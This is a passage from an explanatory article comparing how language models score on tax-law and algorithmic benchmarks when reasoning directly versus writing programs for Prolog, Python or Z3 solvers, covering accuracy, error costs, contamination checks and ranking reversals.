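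If GPT-5's second program was right about as often as its first, at least one of the two was right in about 75 cases (53 + 53 − 31), as many as o3 got right with one program. The same calculation gives o3 about 85. Giving both models a second attempt could therefore cut o3's lead from 22 cases to about 10, if the system could select the right program. The choice is clear when the first program fails to run, as it did in 34 of the 47 cases that GPT-5 missed.

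*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reprints the figures from these agreement tests, for cases in which a zero-shot and a few-shot program agreed, as if they were the few-shot results. Its table therefore lists GPT-4.1 as solving 38 cases in the few-shot setting instead of 87.

A retry loop with error messages, like He and Wang's, would probably get more programs to run, but a repaired program may still be wrong. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) tested GPT-4o on puzzles from the law school admission test. Two rounds of repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 87.8% to 97.4%, and accuracy from 36.1% to 45.7%. After a third round, slightly more programs ran, but accuracy fell back to 36.5%. Part of that swing may be chance, but it isn't safe to assume that each repaired program adds a correct answer.

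Later work on tax and other rules includes a step for repairing faulty programs. *DeonticBench* had a model write Prolog for its cases and allowed a second attempt with feedback from SWI-Prolog. *Law And Order* (2026), which turns tax forms into programs, runs each program on test returns and uses the failures to locate and correct mistakes. The one-attempt rule in the 2025 experiment is therefore stricter than current practice, and nobody has repeated the comparison of GPT-5 and o3 with a retry loop under otherwise identical conditions.

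### What a wrong answer costs

Counting correct answers treats an error of $2 the same as an error of $200,000. Jurayj and colleagues therefore also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost, using a formula based on US tax penalties:

```
cost of one case =
  the amount overstated        if the answer is too high
  20% of the amount            if the answer is too low by more than
  understated                  $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax
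  $270                         if the system abstains
  $0                           otherwise
```

The $270 is the average amount an American spends on filing taxes, according to the US tax authority. The average cost over all 100 cases is the break-even price. This is the least a company could charge per customer if it paid for its system's errors and sent unanswered cases to a professional. The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which was under $1 per case.

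Dana owes $5,875. A program that taxes all her taxable income at 25% returns $8,875, and the overstatement costs $3,000. Writing 3,785 instead of 3,875 makes the answer $90 too low, which costs nothing. An answer of $0 is $5,875 too low and costs 20% of that, or $1,175. Large overstatements are the worst mistakes under this formula because each dollar too high costs five times as much as a dollar too low, and the customer never gets the money back.

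These are the break-even prices in dollars, with 90% confidence intervals:

| | Direct reasoning | Zero-shot translation | Few-shot translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 ± 288 | 123 ± 29 | 16 ± 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 304 ± 226 | 250 ± 85 | 379 ± 155 |
| o3 | 6,432 ± 2,638 | 47 ± 22 | 60 ± 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 533 ± 493 | 229 ± 152 | 248 ± 342 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 739 ± 475 | 2,099 ± 1,254 | 469 ± 273 |

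o3 solved eight more cases than GPT-4.1 by direct reasoning but cost twelve times as much, because its 44 wrong answers cost an average of about $14,600 each, compared with about $1,000 for GPT-4.1's 52. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. When o3 had to reach the same answer twice, its break-even price was still $3,472, so it must have repeated many of its expensive errors. o3 ranks third of the five models at direct reasoning by correct answers but last by cost, behind even V3, which solved only 22 cases.

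Sending every case to a professional would cost $270 per case, less than any of the five models cost with direct reasoning. But only o3 is clearly more expensive, because the intervals for the other four all include $270.

With zero-shot translation, o3 was both the most accurate and the cheapest, and its advantage over GPT-5 was larger than chance would explain. With few-shot translation, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, solving one more case than GPT-5, but its break-even price was about 16 times as high. GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost about $230 in total, while GPT-4.1's eight cost more than $23,000. GPT-4.1 solved 87 cases with few-shot translation and 39 with zero-shot translation, but it cost about as much in both settings.

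The interval for GPT-4.1's few-shot price is wider than the price, so one or two large errors probably account for most of it. The data therefore do not establish that GPT-5 is cheaper in that setting. The chat version of Llama 3.3 is an extreme example. Its break-even price with zero-shot translation was $252,028 ± $414,050, and a single overstatement of about $25 million would produce almost exactly that average and range. With only 100 cases, one very large error can change the order of the models, so a ranking by cost needs many more cases than a ranking by correct answers.

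Checking for agreement removes some of these errors. When GPT-4.1 had to produce the same answer from two few-shot programs, its break-even price dropped from $248 to $40, and nearly all of the remaining $40 came from 14 abstentions. The same check raised GPT-5's price from $15.78 to $29.28, because the additional abstentions cost more than the errors they prevented. The published paper attributes the $15.78 to two agreeing attempts, but its table lists that price for a single attempt.

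A stricter check can also be too expensive. When GPT-4.1's few-shot program had to match its direct answer, the model answered 47 cases, all correctly, and abstained on the other 53. The break-even price was $143, more than three times the price when two few-shot programs had to agree, although that setup returned five wrong answers.

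## When a solver narrows the gaps between models

Kordjamshidi and colleagues returned to the SARA tax cases in May 2026 with twelve models, including several released after the 2025 experiment. For direct reasoning, each model received the statutes in English. For the Prolog setting, the model wrote only the facts of the case, with a long guide to the vocabulary in its prompt, and the Prolog engine combined those facts with the hand-written statutes. These are the percentages of tax amounts that were exactly right:

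| | Direct reasoning | Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| o1 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 |
| o4-mini | 59.4 | 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.3 | 71.9 |

With the solver, the gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 74 points to 16. GPT-4o gains 72 points, while GPT-5.1 gains one point, which is a single case. Because the scores are so much closer together, there is very little to interpret in how the models rank with Prolog.

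All the scores are multiples of 1/96, so the test had 96 cases. With that many cases, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5.4 points. Two models must therefore differ by roughly 11 points for the difference to be significant. Eleven of the twelve models scored between 79.2% and 87.5%, so no two of them differ significantly. Llama, the twelfth, scored significantly lower than the top four, but only before any correction for the number of comparisons.

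A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite order). It is about 0.45 between the two columns, and about 0.29 without Llama. A column whose order is mostly chance cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if the same ability lies behind both columns, so these low figures don't show that reasoning and translating are separate abilities.

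### The same test with different numbers

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also built SARA+, a set of altered versions of the benchmark. They had GPT-5.2 change numbers in the statutes, identically in the English and the Prolog, and change the amounts in the cases by up to 30%. They ran the altered Prolog programs to get the new answers. For example, if Dana's town ended its 10% band at $23,000 instead of $20,000, she would owe $5,425, and a model that had memorized the original answer of $5,875 would be wrong.

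The direct-reasoning ranking carries over to similar problems better than the Prolog ranking does. When both the statutes and the cases are altered, the rank correlation with the original order is 0.94 for direct reasoning and about 0.34 for Prolog. In the Prolog ranking, o4-mini falls from fourth place to last, and GPT-5 rises from a tie for fifth to first.

One of the altered versions changes the statutes but not the cases. The model translates the same descriptions, and Prolog applies the new rules. Even so, o4-mini's score drops from 85% to 69%, and o1's from 79% to 66%. Some of the drop may come from facts that a model left out, which can be harmless under the old rules but matter under the new ones. The rest is probably variation between runs. A lead of 5 or 10 points in the Prolog column is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

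### Claude Opus 4, from near the bottom to the top

Claude Opus 4, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues included only in the second round of tests, fits this interpretation least well. It was among the weaker models at direct reasoning but had the highest Prolog score on the original cases.

| | Original: direct | Original: Prolog | Both changed: direct | Both changed: Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
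| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 90 | 34 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 66 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 83 | 74 | 89 |

On the original cases, Opus 4 trails GPT-5.1 by 33 points without the solver and leads it by 7 points with Prolog. The interaction is 40 points (z = 4.9), so the solver clearly helps Opus 4 more than GPT-5.1. The lead with Prolog is much less certain (z = 1.4), and it may be overstated because Opus 4 was singled out for ranking first among twelve models.

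With Prolog, Opus 4 stays ahead of GPT-5.1 in all three altered versions, by 2 to 6 points. If the four versions were separate tests of 96 cases each, the combined lead would have a z-score of only about 1.8, and they are not really separate, because the altered cases derive from the originals. The apparent reversal between Opus 4 and GPT-5 disappears in the altered versions, where GPT-5 scores higher with Prolog every time. GPT-5 also beats Opus 4 by a wide margin at direct reasoning in all four versions. On this evidence, an office that wanted a model to write facts for a solver would have no good reason to prefer Opus 4 to GPT-5.

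### How much of the law the model has to translate

The Prolog setting provides both a solver and a ready-made translation of the law. The study by Sadowski and Chudziak includes an intermediate setting, which helps separate the effect of the solver from that of the translation.

They tested two reasoning models and eight others on 96 SARA tax cases, accepting answers within 10% of the true tax. In the middle setting, the model wrote a Python program for both the law and the case. In the third, a system called SOLAR, o1 had already turned the law into a fixed vocabulary, a set of logical rules and a Python function. The tested model described the case in that vocabulary, and software applied the rules. These are the average scores:

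| | Reasoning models | Other models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 87.0 | 18.8 | 68.2 |
| Python, including the law | 95.4 | 58.3 | 37.1 |
| SOLAR | 82.3 | 76.4 | 5.9 |

Writing a program nearly halves the gap, and having the law ready-made removes most of what is left. (Two of the eight other models could not complete the SOLAR runs, but leaving them out of every row would barely change the result.)

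The gap also narrows because both reasoning models did worse with SOLAR than by direct reasoning. One cause was that o1's vocabulary had no term for itemized deductions. A model could read that a taxpayer had four of them, worth $9,582 in total, but have no way to record them. Such a flaw caps every model's score at the same level, which narrows the gap without improving the weaker models.

The ranking of two models may also reverse between the two program settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash led DeepSeek-V3 by 62.0% to 22.5% when they had to write the whole program, but with SOLAR, DeepSeek-V3 led by 82.3% to 64.6%. The z-scores for these differences are 6.0 and 2.8, and the second is slightly below the cutoff of about 3.1 that a strict correction for all 28 pairs of models would require. But DeepSeek-V3 was also uneven in the 2025 experiment, solving 11 cases when it had to translate the law and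 78 when it did not.

The wording of the direct prompt probably made the original gaps larger. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked for a "brief explanation" followed by the answer. A reasoning model can do a long calculation before writing that explanation, but a chat model like GPT-4o has to do the calculation within it. Some of the 72 points that GPT-4o gained from Prolog might therefore have come from a prompt that let it write more.

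### Yes-or-no questions give the opposite result

SARA's other questions require the model to judge whether a statement about a case is true under the statutes. On 272 of these, all twelve models in the first table did worse with Prolog. Direct scores ranged from 83.5% to 94.9% and Prolog scores from 81.1% to 86.8%. GPT-4o lost 1.5 points and o4-mini lost 11.8. The range of scores again shrank by about half, this time mainly because models that were better at direct reasoning lost more.

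The totals combine two kinds of question, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues report each separately for the group that includes Opus 4. On the 100 questions that involve calculation, the three weakest direct reasoners (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama) gained 5 to 14 points from Prolog, and the rest changed little. On the other 172 questions, which are about concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, every model lost 6 to 16 points.

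Conceptual questions leave little arithmetic for the solver, but the model must still follow every convention of the vocabulary. In a marriage, both people must appear as `agent_`. In a residence, the person is the `agent_` and the house is the `patient_`. A model that swaps these roles may have understood the case, but the rule will not match and the answer may be wrong. All twelve models scored between 76% and 81% on these questions with Prolog, although the correct hand-written facts would have produced the right answer every time. The narrow range suggests that the models had trouble with the same conventions.

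### Whether a direct-reasoning lead is memory

A model may also do well by direct reasoning because its training data included the test, a problem known as contamination. This could easily have happened with SARA. Holzenberger and colleagues put their Prolog translations online in 2020, and Jurayj and colleagues note that the dataset is part of LegalBench, a popular collection of legal tests.

Contamination alone can change a ranking. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models before any training as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions word for word, with their answers, including 80% of the GSM8K test. When Qin and colleagues counted all such questions as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell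 from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last. The model could presumably have solved some of those problems without having seen them, so the lower score probably understates its real ability.

The evidence for SARA is less direct. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a multiple-choice quiz from *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023). Each question offers an original test item, three copies in which a language model has replaced a few words with synonyms (such as "no additional taxpayer" for "no other taxpayer"), and "none of the provided options". A model that picks the original far more often than chance has probably seen it before.

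Models also favor certain positions, such as option A, whatever the options contain. The quiz therefore runs first with four reworded copies and no original, to find the positions that a model rarely picks. The originals then go into those positions, and a formula removes the remaining effect of chance:

```
contamination = (p_original − p_reworded) / (1 − p_reworded)
```

If a model picks position B in 10% of questions when that position holds a reworded copy and in 64% when it holds the original, the result is (0.64 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 60%. On SARA, the lower estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

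Golchin and Surdeanu tested the quiz by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on two datasets. It detected 70% to 87% contamination when every sampled item had been in the training data, and at most 5% when none had. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 on benchmark questions with newly written answers, but its quiz scores did not track how much material they had added. They also suspect that models can recognize the reworded copies by their less natural style. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning unusual words and any change to dates, amounts or legal terms. But the original is still the only option that a language model has not edited, and a more capable model may be better at noticing that.

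Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that models with high quiz scores tend to have high direct scores, but that quiz scores are only weakly related to Prolog scores. Among the nine models with figures for both the quiz and the first round of tests, the rank correlation between quiz and direct scores is about 0.7 for both kinds of question. For Prolog, it is about 0.5 on tax amounts but 0.76 on yes-or-no questions, which is no weaker than for direct reasoning. Memorization could produce this pattern, because the Prolog facts are public and remembering them could help with translation too. General progress could also produce it, if newer models are better at reasoning, translating and spotting an unedited sentence. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not establish a cause.

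SARA+ is a better test because a memorized answer doesn't help once the numbers have changed. With both statutes and cases altered, the average score on tax amounts fell from 58% to 50% with direct reasoning and from 83% to 80% with Prolog. The models with the highest quiz scores did not lose the most, as they should have if memory had caused the larger drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a quiz score of at least 78%, lost 2 points, while GPT-4.1, at 31%, lost 10. Models also kept most of their leads. GPT-5.1 was 40 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on the original cases and 34 points ahead on the altered ones, so memory of the answers can explain only a small part of that lead.

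The results on yes-or-no questions that involve calculation look more suspicious. With direct reasoning, GPT-5.2 fell from 96% to 70% when both statutes and cases changed, while GPT-4.1 rose from 80% to 84%, so their order reversed even though the method stayed the same. Memorization would explain this, but the altered questions may also be harder, because their false statements differ from the true amount by only 1% to 5%. The answer key could also be a cause, because it comes from the altered Prolog, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked all the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. Where the English and the Prolog conflict, a model that correctly follows the English is marked wrong, while a model that uses the Prolog rules may still match the key.

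## How translation and execution combine into a score

With a solver connected, the model writes code instead of sentences, and the solver carries out the steps instead of the model. A change in the score could come from either difference.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate translation from execution. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a Python program for each problem, then either worked out the result in text or had an interpreter run the program. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, it scored 94.7% in text and 94.4% with the interpreter. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, it scored 49.7% in text and 68.0% with the interpreter. The interpreter helped only where the arithmetic was hard. However, the two methods used different prompts, so the programs were not identical.

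In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by running the exact program the model had worked through.

### One program, simulated and run

The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic on long numbers, sorting, and finding the shortest route through a network. Six models attempted every problem three times, with different random seeds, by three routes:

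- **Words:** the model reasons in sentences, and the prompt forbids code.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, then works through it in text to reach an answer.
- **Run code:** Python runs the same program.

For Dana's tax, the model on the simulated route would write the six-line program and then note that `taxable` is 35,500, `low` is 20,000, and so on. On the run route, Python would calculate those values. These are the average scores:

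| Route | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Words | 17.21 |
| Simulated code | 17.37 |
| Run code | 48.84 |

Writing code instead of sentences made almost no difference by itself (95% confidence interval: −0.30 to +0.61 points). Running the code added 31.47 points (interval: 29.20 to 33.71).

More than half of that gain came from six NP-hard tasks, for which no known method is fast on every large case. One is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On these tasks, the models solved 17.6% of problems in words and 69.7% by running code. Python had access to libraries such as PuLP, which solves optimization problems, so a program could solve the hardest part with a single line. A model simulating that line has no visible steps to follow. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the libraries' algorithms as well as from Python's reliability.

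No model solved any of the 106 problems in ten other tasks by any route. One of these tasks is sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the failures may well come from the answer format or the marking. These zeros lower all three scores and slightly narrow the gaps between them.

### Where the 31 points come from

Because the simulated and run routes share a program, each attempt falls into one of four groups. Tong and colleagues report the two groups in which only one route was right, and the other two follow from the total scores. These are percentages of all attempts:

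| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run right | 15.76 | 33.08 |
| Run wrong or failed | 1.61 | 49.55 |

Adding along the top row gives the score for running the code, and adding down the left column gives the score for simulating it. The 15.76% that both routes got right cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

```
run code        = 15.76 + 33.08 = 48.84
simulated code  = 15.76 +  1.61 = 17.37
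gap             = 33.08 −  1.61 = 31.47
```

Tong and colleagues write this as a decomposition of risk, meaning the chance of a wrong answer. Let C be the event that the program returns the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the share of those cases in which the simulation still goes wrong, and r the share of the remaining cases in which the simulation is right anyway. Then:

```
gap = P(C) × e − P(not C) × r
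    = 0.4884 × 0.677 − 0.5116 × 0.031
    = 0.3308 − 0.0161
```

The equation holds for any model by definition, so the empirical finding is how large e and r are. Models that had written a working program still reached the wrong answer 68% of the time when they simulated it. When the program was wrong or failed to run, simulating it led to the right answer only 3% of the time. The 3% may overstate how often models repair a bad program, because a model can ignore its code and answer from the question.

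The value of e depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested execution alone by giving newer models finished Python and C++ programs and having them predict the results without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8% of the time with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with reasoning off or minimal. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 63.8% and 8.6%. A current reasoning model would therefore probably gain less from an interpreter than the six models in the three-route study did.

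It would still gain something on long computations. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning, predicted 93.0% of final outputs when the inputs led to short runs and 77.0% when they led to longer runs of the same programs. The longer runs also involved different numbers and different paths through the programs, so length may not explain the whole drop. When the model had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop, it was right 65.5% of the time.

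### Why code might be no worse than words

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code should be no worse than sentences for writing down a solution. They divide a written solution into a core, which determines the answer, and surface detail, which does not affect it. For Dana's tax, the core is the deduction, the tax bands and the rates. The surface detail includes variable names in the code and the choice between "leaves 35,500" and "so 35,500 is taxable" in the sentences.

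They assume that both versions contain the same core, and that sentences have all the surface variation of code plus some more. The extra variation is pure noise, which averages out to zero and carries no information about the answer. A linear formula then turns the solution into an answer by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results. Its expected squared error has two parts:

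```
error = error from the core + penalty for relying on surface detail
```

The error from the core is the same for code and sentences. With one surface feature, the penalty is its squared weight times its variance (a measure of how much it varies). If the weight is 0.5 and the variance is 1 in code and 3 in sentences, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.75. Code cannot do worse than sentences, whatever the weights, and the two tie if the formula ignores surface detail.

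This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the extra words are noise. A language model is far more complicated than a linear formula, and the benchmark marks answers right or wrong instead of measuring squared error. The most important assumption is that the code contains everything needed for the answer. This fails whenever the model mistranslates the problem, or when a rule such as "children who live at home" is hard to express in Python. Tong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the theory as a source of intuition, not as a new general theorem about language models.

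In another test of the idea, models translated their programs back into sentences, then answered the questions using either these translations or the reasoning they had originally written in words. The two scores did not differ significantly overall, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its original reasoning. The translation did worse than the original reasoning however many examples the translator received, and was 13 points behind when it received none. Useful information may have been missing from the code or lost when the code was translated back into sentences, so this is weaker evidence than the near-tie between words and simulated code.

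### When two models swap places

None of these papers gives a rule for when two models change order. The rule below is a simplification that does not come from any of them. It splits each score into two factors:

```
direct score ≈ right plan × right execution in text
solver score ≈ right translation × program runs
```

"Right translation" here means the share of programs that give the right answer, among those that run. Model A wins without the solver and loses with it when:

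```
plan(A) × execution(A)   >  plan(B) × execution(B)
translation(A) × runs(A) <  translation(B) × runs(B)
```

Suppose the tax office in Dana's town had measured all four factors for its two models. These numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Right execution in text | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| **Direct score** | **0.72** | **0.55** |
| Right translation | 0.80 | 0.85 |
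| Program runs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Solver score** | **0.40** | **0.77** |

Most of A's 17-point lead in direct reasoning comes from execution. If B made as few execution errors as A, it would score 0.68. The solver takes over execution, so A's main advantage no longer counts. The score instead depends on how well each model writes programs, which the direct test did not measure. B is slightly better at translating the problem and much better at writing programs that run.

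The table also shows that the office could raise A's score by getting more of its programs to run. If A's programs ran as often as B's, A would score 0.72 and B's lead would shrink from 36 points to about 4, too small to tell from chance with 100 problems. To match B, A would need 96% of its programs to run. In the tax experiment, GPT-5 scored lower than o3 at zero-shot translation mainly because fewer of its programs ran.

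*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for splitting the direct score into a plan and its execution, because it tested the two separately. For a worker who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, a model had to write the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test and calculate its value in another. Without a chain of thought, small Llama and Qwen models were better at writing expressions than at calculating them. Adding one raised accuracy by 59 points on the calculations, but by only 7 to 18 points on writing expressions.

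Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3 8B as it answered one-step problems. The choice between adding and subtracting appeared in the middle layers, and the calculation came a few layers later. When they replaced the internal signal for "add" with the one for "subtract", the model's answer for 5 and 3 changed from 8 to 2. At least on simple problems, the model seems to choose the operation before computing the answer.

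Execution matters more as a problem gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete plan, consisting of a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 steps long for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

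If every step is equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Both are over 99.8% accurate on a single step, but the difference lets GPT-5 handle lists 18 times as long. Sinha and colleagues found that assuming a constant error rate overestimates the accuracy of models without a reasoning mode, which make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones.

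In the invented example, making every problem five times as long would lower A's execution from 0.80 to 0.33 (0.80<sup>5</sup>) and B's from 0.65 to 0.12. Their direct scores would fall to 0.29 and 0.10. If the extra steps were only more passes through a loop, the solver scores would stay the same. A can therefore score about three times as high as B on a test with long calculations, even though B remains the better choice for the office's solver.

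The solver score splits exactly into its two factors if failed programs count as wrong. *Draft-and-Prune* lists both for three models on puzzles from the law school admission test. Each model wrote ten programs per puzzle. The system discarded any program that failed, or for which the solver found no answer or several, and took a vote among the rest. A puzzle counts as "usable" here if at least one program survived:

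| | Chain of thought | Usable | Right when usable | Solver score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1 | 93.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |

The last column is the product of the middle two. The gap between Kimi and GLM falls from 47 points to 15, but the order does not change. Ten attempts brought both factors close to 1 for every model, which left little room for the order to change. The comparison also favors the solver, because only the solver scores came from ten attempts and a vote.

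Multiplying the two factors is less accurate when a system can score points without a correct program. *To CoT or not to CoT?* used a random guess among the three possible answers whenever a program failed on FOLIO. Nearly 47% of Mistral 7B's programs failed, so about 16 of its 48.8 points probably came from guessing. The factors can also depend on one another, since a problem with a confusing plan may take more steps. Multiplying two averages from different sets of problems therefore gives only a rough estimate.

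### The order of the six models

The average scores in the three-route study hide a change in the ranking. These are the percentages for each model:

| | Words | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
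| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

When the models simulate running code instead of reasoning in words, only the bottom two change places, and they are less than 2 points apart. When Python runs the code, Haiku drops from first to fifth and Codestral, a model specialized for code, rises from fourth to first. The rank correlation with the ranking for reasoning in words is 0.94 for simulated code but only 0.2 for code run in Python.

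Most leads are small when the models' code is run, but the reversal between Haiku and Codestral is probably real. Haiku leads by 8.3 points when the models reason in words and trails by 5.6 when their code is run. The z-scores for these gaps are 5.0 and 2.6 if the three attempts at each problem count as one observation, and 8.7 and 4.6 if they count as independent. The right values lie between these. A strict correction for comparing 15 pairs of models on two routes would require a z-score of about 3.1. Haiku's lead is above that either way, but Codestral's lead is a little less secure because its lower estimate falls short.

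The failed programs suggest why the order changed. About 32% of Haiku's failures were programs that ran out of time, against 3% of Codestral's. Combining these failure rates with the scores gives rough values for the two factors:

| | Program runs | Right when it runs | Run-code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Codestral | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Haiku's programs were right slightly more often when they finished, but fewer of them finished. The estimates are approximate because the failure breakdown leaves out programs that ran but returned an answer in the wrong form. The programs that finished may also have been written for easier problems.

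A program that runs out of time may still describe the problem correctly. For example, it might try every possible round trip through the cities, which is valid but slow. Up to 17% of Haiku's attempts time out. If a third of those programs would eventually have reached the right answer, a longer time limit would have let Haiku catch up with Codestral. Choosing a fast method is a useful skill, but it is different from understanding the problem, and the time limit determines how much it affects the score.

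Other models keep their order. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B ranked the same on GSM-Hard whether they used chain of thought, worked through a program in text, or had an interpreter run the program. Using the interpreter raised all four scores by 18 to 26 points over chain of thought, and these gains were too similar to change the ranking.

### Newer models and missing answers

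Most of the six models are small or old, and all 40 tasks have a single answer that software can check. The results may not carry over to stronger models, or to work where nobody can say exactly what the program should do. Tong and colleagues partly addressed the first concern by testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 of the problems. They report that running code was again the best route for both models, though by smaller margins.

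The reported percentages do not all cover the same problems, however. For Opus 4.6, they cover 330 problems in words, 158 with simulated code and only 138 with run code. For a similar table, Tong and colleagues explain that the totals depend on how many answers their software could parse, which is probably the reason here too. The table shows the reported scores alongside scores that count every missing answer as wrong:

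| | Words | Simulated code | Run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reported | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Opus 4.6, missing counted as wrong | 49.7 | 33.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4, reported | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4, missing counted as wrong | 42.6 | 41.4 | 50.0 |

By the reported scores, Opus 4.6 is ahead on every route and does best when Python runs its code. If missing answers count as wrong, running code is its worst route, and it leads GPT-5.4 by 7 points when reasoning in words but trails by 19 when Python runs the code. The 19-point deficit is far larger than chance would explain (z = 5.3), but the 7-point lead falls just short of statistical significance (z = 1.9).

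Neither way of counting is clearly right. If Opus 4.6 wrote programs or answers in an unusable form, an office that depended on them would have to count them as failures. If the testers' software lost good answers, the missing cases aren't evidence about the model. The 138 problems that remain may also be easier than the rest, which would inflate the 77.5%. Scoring both models on only the problems for which both have answers would remove that difficulty, but it would still ignore how often each model fails to produce an answer.

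Two models specialized for code show a similar problem. In the reported scores, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 beat Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 47.7% to 30.2% when reasoning in words, and the gap appears to compress when their code was run, with both at about 56%. However, Grok's score with run code covers only 284 problems, compared with 350 in words. If the missing problems count as wrong, that score falls to 45.4%, slightly below its score in words.

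## Why a strong reasoner can write a poor formal program

In the tax experiment, two reasoning models wrote Prolog facts much less reliably than the chat models built on the same base. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought teaches a model to imitate the steps a Prolog engine would carry out, even though its task is to turn text into symbols. Asked for a Z3 description of Dana's tax, such a model might start working backward to her income instead of writing down the tax rule.

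If this hypothesis is right, reasoning models should solve problems even when the prompt asks only for a program, and this should make their programs worse. Later studies confirm that the models solve the problems in such cases, but show little sign that this harms the programs.

### Calendars, trips and meetings

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared direct reasoning with translation on four kinds of problem: finding a free slot in several calendars, planning a trip through several cities, scheduling meetings around San Francisco, and solving the house puzzles of ZebraLogic. The study used 100 problems of each kind, four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two chat models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model answered directly, wrote Python programs, and wrote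 programs that call Z3. In one version, a model could revise a program up to five times if the program crashed or found no solution.

According to the abstract, translation did worse than direct reasoning in 15 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models and four kinds of problem. The body of the paper reports 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the chat models, or 16 in total. The mismatch is too small to affect the overall result.

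Translation into a program scored below direct answering more often for reasoning models, as the hypothesis predicts, but this is weak evidence. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time. The test also compares each model's programs with its own direct answers. A strong reasoner's direct score is high, so its programs can score below it and still be better than a chat model's. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues found that the better direct reasoners were often the better translators too. This held even for R1 and V3, whose ranking reversed on the tax cases. The programming language may explain the different outcome, because R1 wrote Python in this study, while its failures on the tax cases were mostly Prolog programs that did not run.

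Most of the 80 faulty GPT-5 and Qwen3 programs examined in the paper contained a wrongly stated constraint, which was the fault in 95% of Qwen3's cases. One program, for example, used 9:16 as a meeting time instead of 9:18. Neither Python nor Z3 can detect such a mistake, so it never triggers a revision. The paper's conclusion also lists missing constraints as a cause, but these were much less common.

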